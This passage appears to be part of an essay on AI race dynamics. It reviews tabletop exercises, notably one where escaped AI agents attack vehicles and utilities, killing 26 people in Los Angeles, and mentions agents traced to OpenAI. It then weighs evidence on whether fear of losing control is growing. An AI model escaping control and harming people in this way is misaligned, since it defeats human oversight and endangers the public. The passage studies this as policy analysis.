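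In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, players dealt with AI that had already escaped. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest analysts. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading around the world.

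Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should respond by moving to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched the attack, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought the United States couldn't do both. This supports Des Browne's view that governments have a common interest in stopping uncontrolled AI, but only once they know they are facing it. In the exercise, somebody tells them. OpenAI took four days after the victim announced the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents, and a president who suspected Beijing might not wait that long.

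These exercises are better at showing what a decision depends on than at predicting it. RAND's notetakers recorded the issues that players argued about, so their notes don't show what share of players would have chosen restraint. The players are all on the American side, and none has to face shareholders or an election. Two Moonshots also assumes the point that Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes, because its players start from a report that China is sprinting. Girven says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness".

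Many of the other exercises are about people misusing AI. In one set, 119 players dealt with a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). In another, senior German, Dutch and French officials faced criminals using a government-backed model for cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

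In an older game, Intelligence Rising, some players represent companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), its developers found that the firms usually ended up racing, emphasising safety to governments "but often deprioritizing it internally". Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader. The developers built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its design may have steered players towards these outcomes. But Brundage saw much the same behaviour from real companies.

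Smith and colleagues think the American government will probably deal with AGI by responding to one crisis after another, rather than mainly by making policy in advance. If they are right, the government's choice depends heavily on which crisis comes first. A Chinese breakthrough would strengthen those who want to race, while an escaped AI that did limited damage would strengthen those who want an agreement, provided someone correctly worked out what had happened.

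### Is the fear of losing control growing?

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, restraint becomes stable once states consider losing control bad enough, and they argue that the perceived harm is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the statement that year comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite Biden's executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley summit, and the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries then set up. They conclude that fear of losing control has become "a concrete driver of state policy".

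Nearly all of this happened in 2023 and 2024, and the trend of 2023 was a poor guide to 2025. By the time their paper came out in May 2026, Trump had revoked Biden's order and Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, including most of the government's AI staff.

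The polls don't show a trend either. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, but one poll can't show that concern is rising. Roussel and colleagues also cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroborating the finding that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Reuters/Ipsos poll was more than two years older and asked a different question, whether AI threatened humanity's future.

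Events since May 2026 support them better than their own evidence does. The June directives, Amodei's change of mind and the December deadlines suggest that people in power take the danger more seriously than they did in 2025. The American government still rejects a slowdown, so the fear would have to grow much more before it accepted one.

Fear of ruin would also have to grow faster than the desire to win, because the model compares how bad ruin is with how good winning is, and the same news can raise both. Suppose a government counts ruin as a loss of 100 and winning as a gain of 50. The ratio is 2, which puts two equal states in a trust dilemma, since their threshold for leaving an outright race was about 1.6. If a year of astonishing progress in AI then persuades the government that ruin would be a loss of 300 and winning a gain of 200, its fear of ruin has tripled, but it races because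 the ratio has fallen to 1.5.
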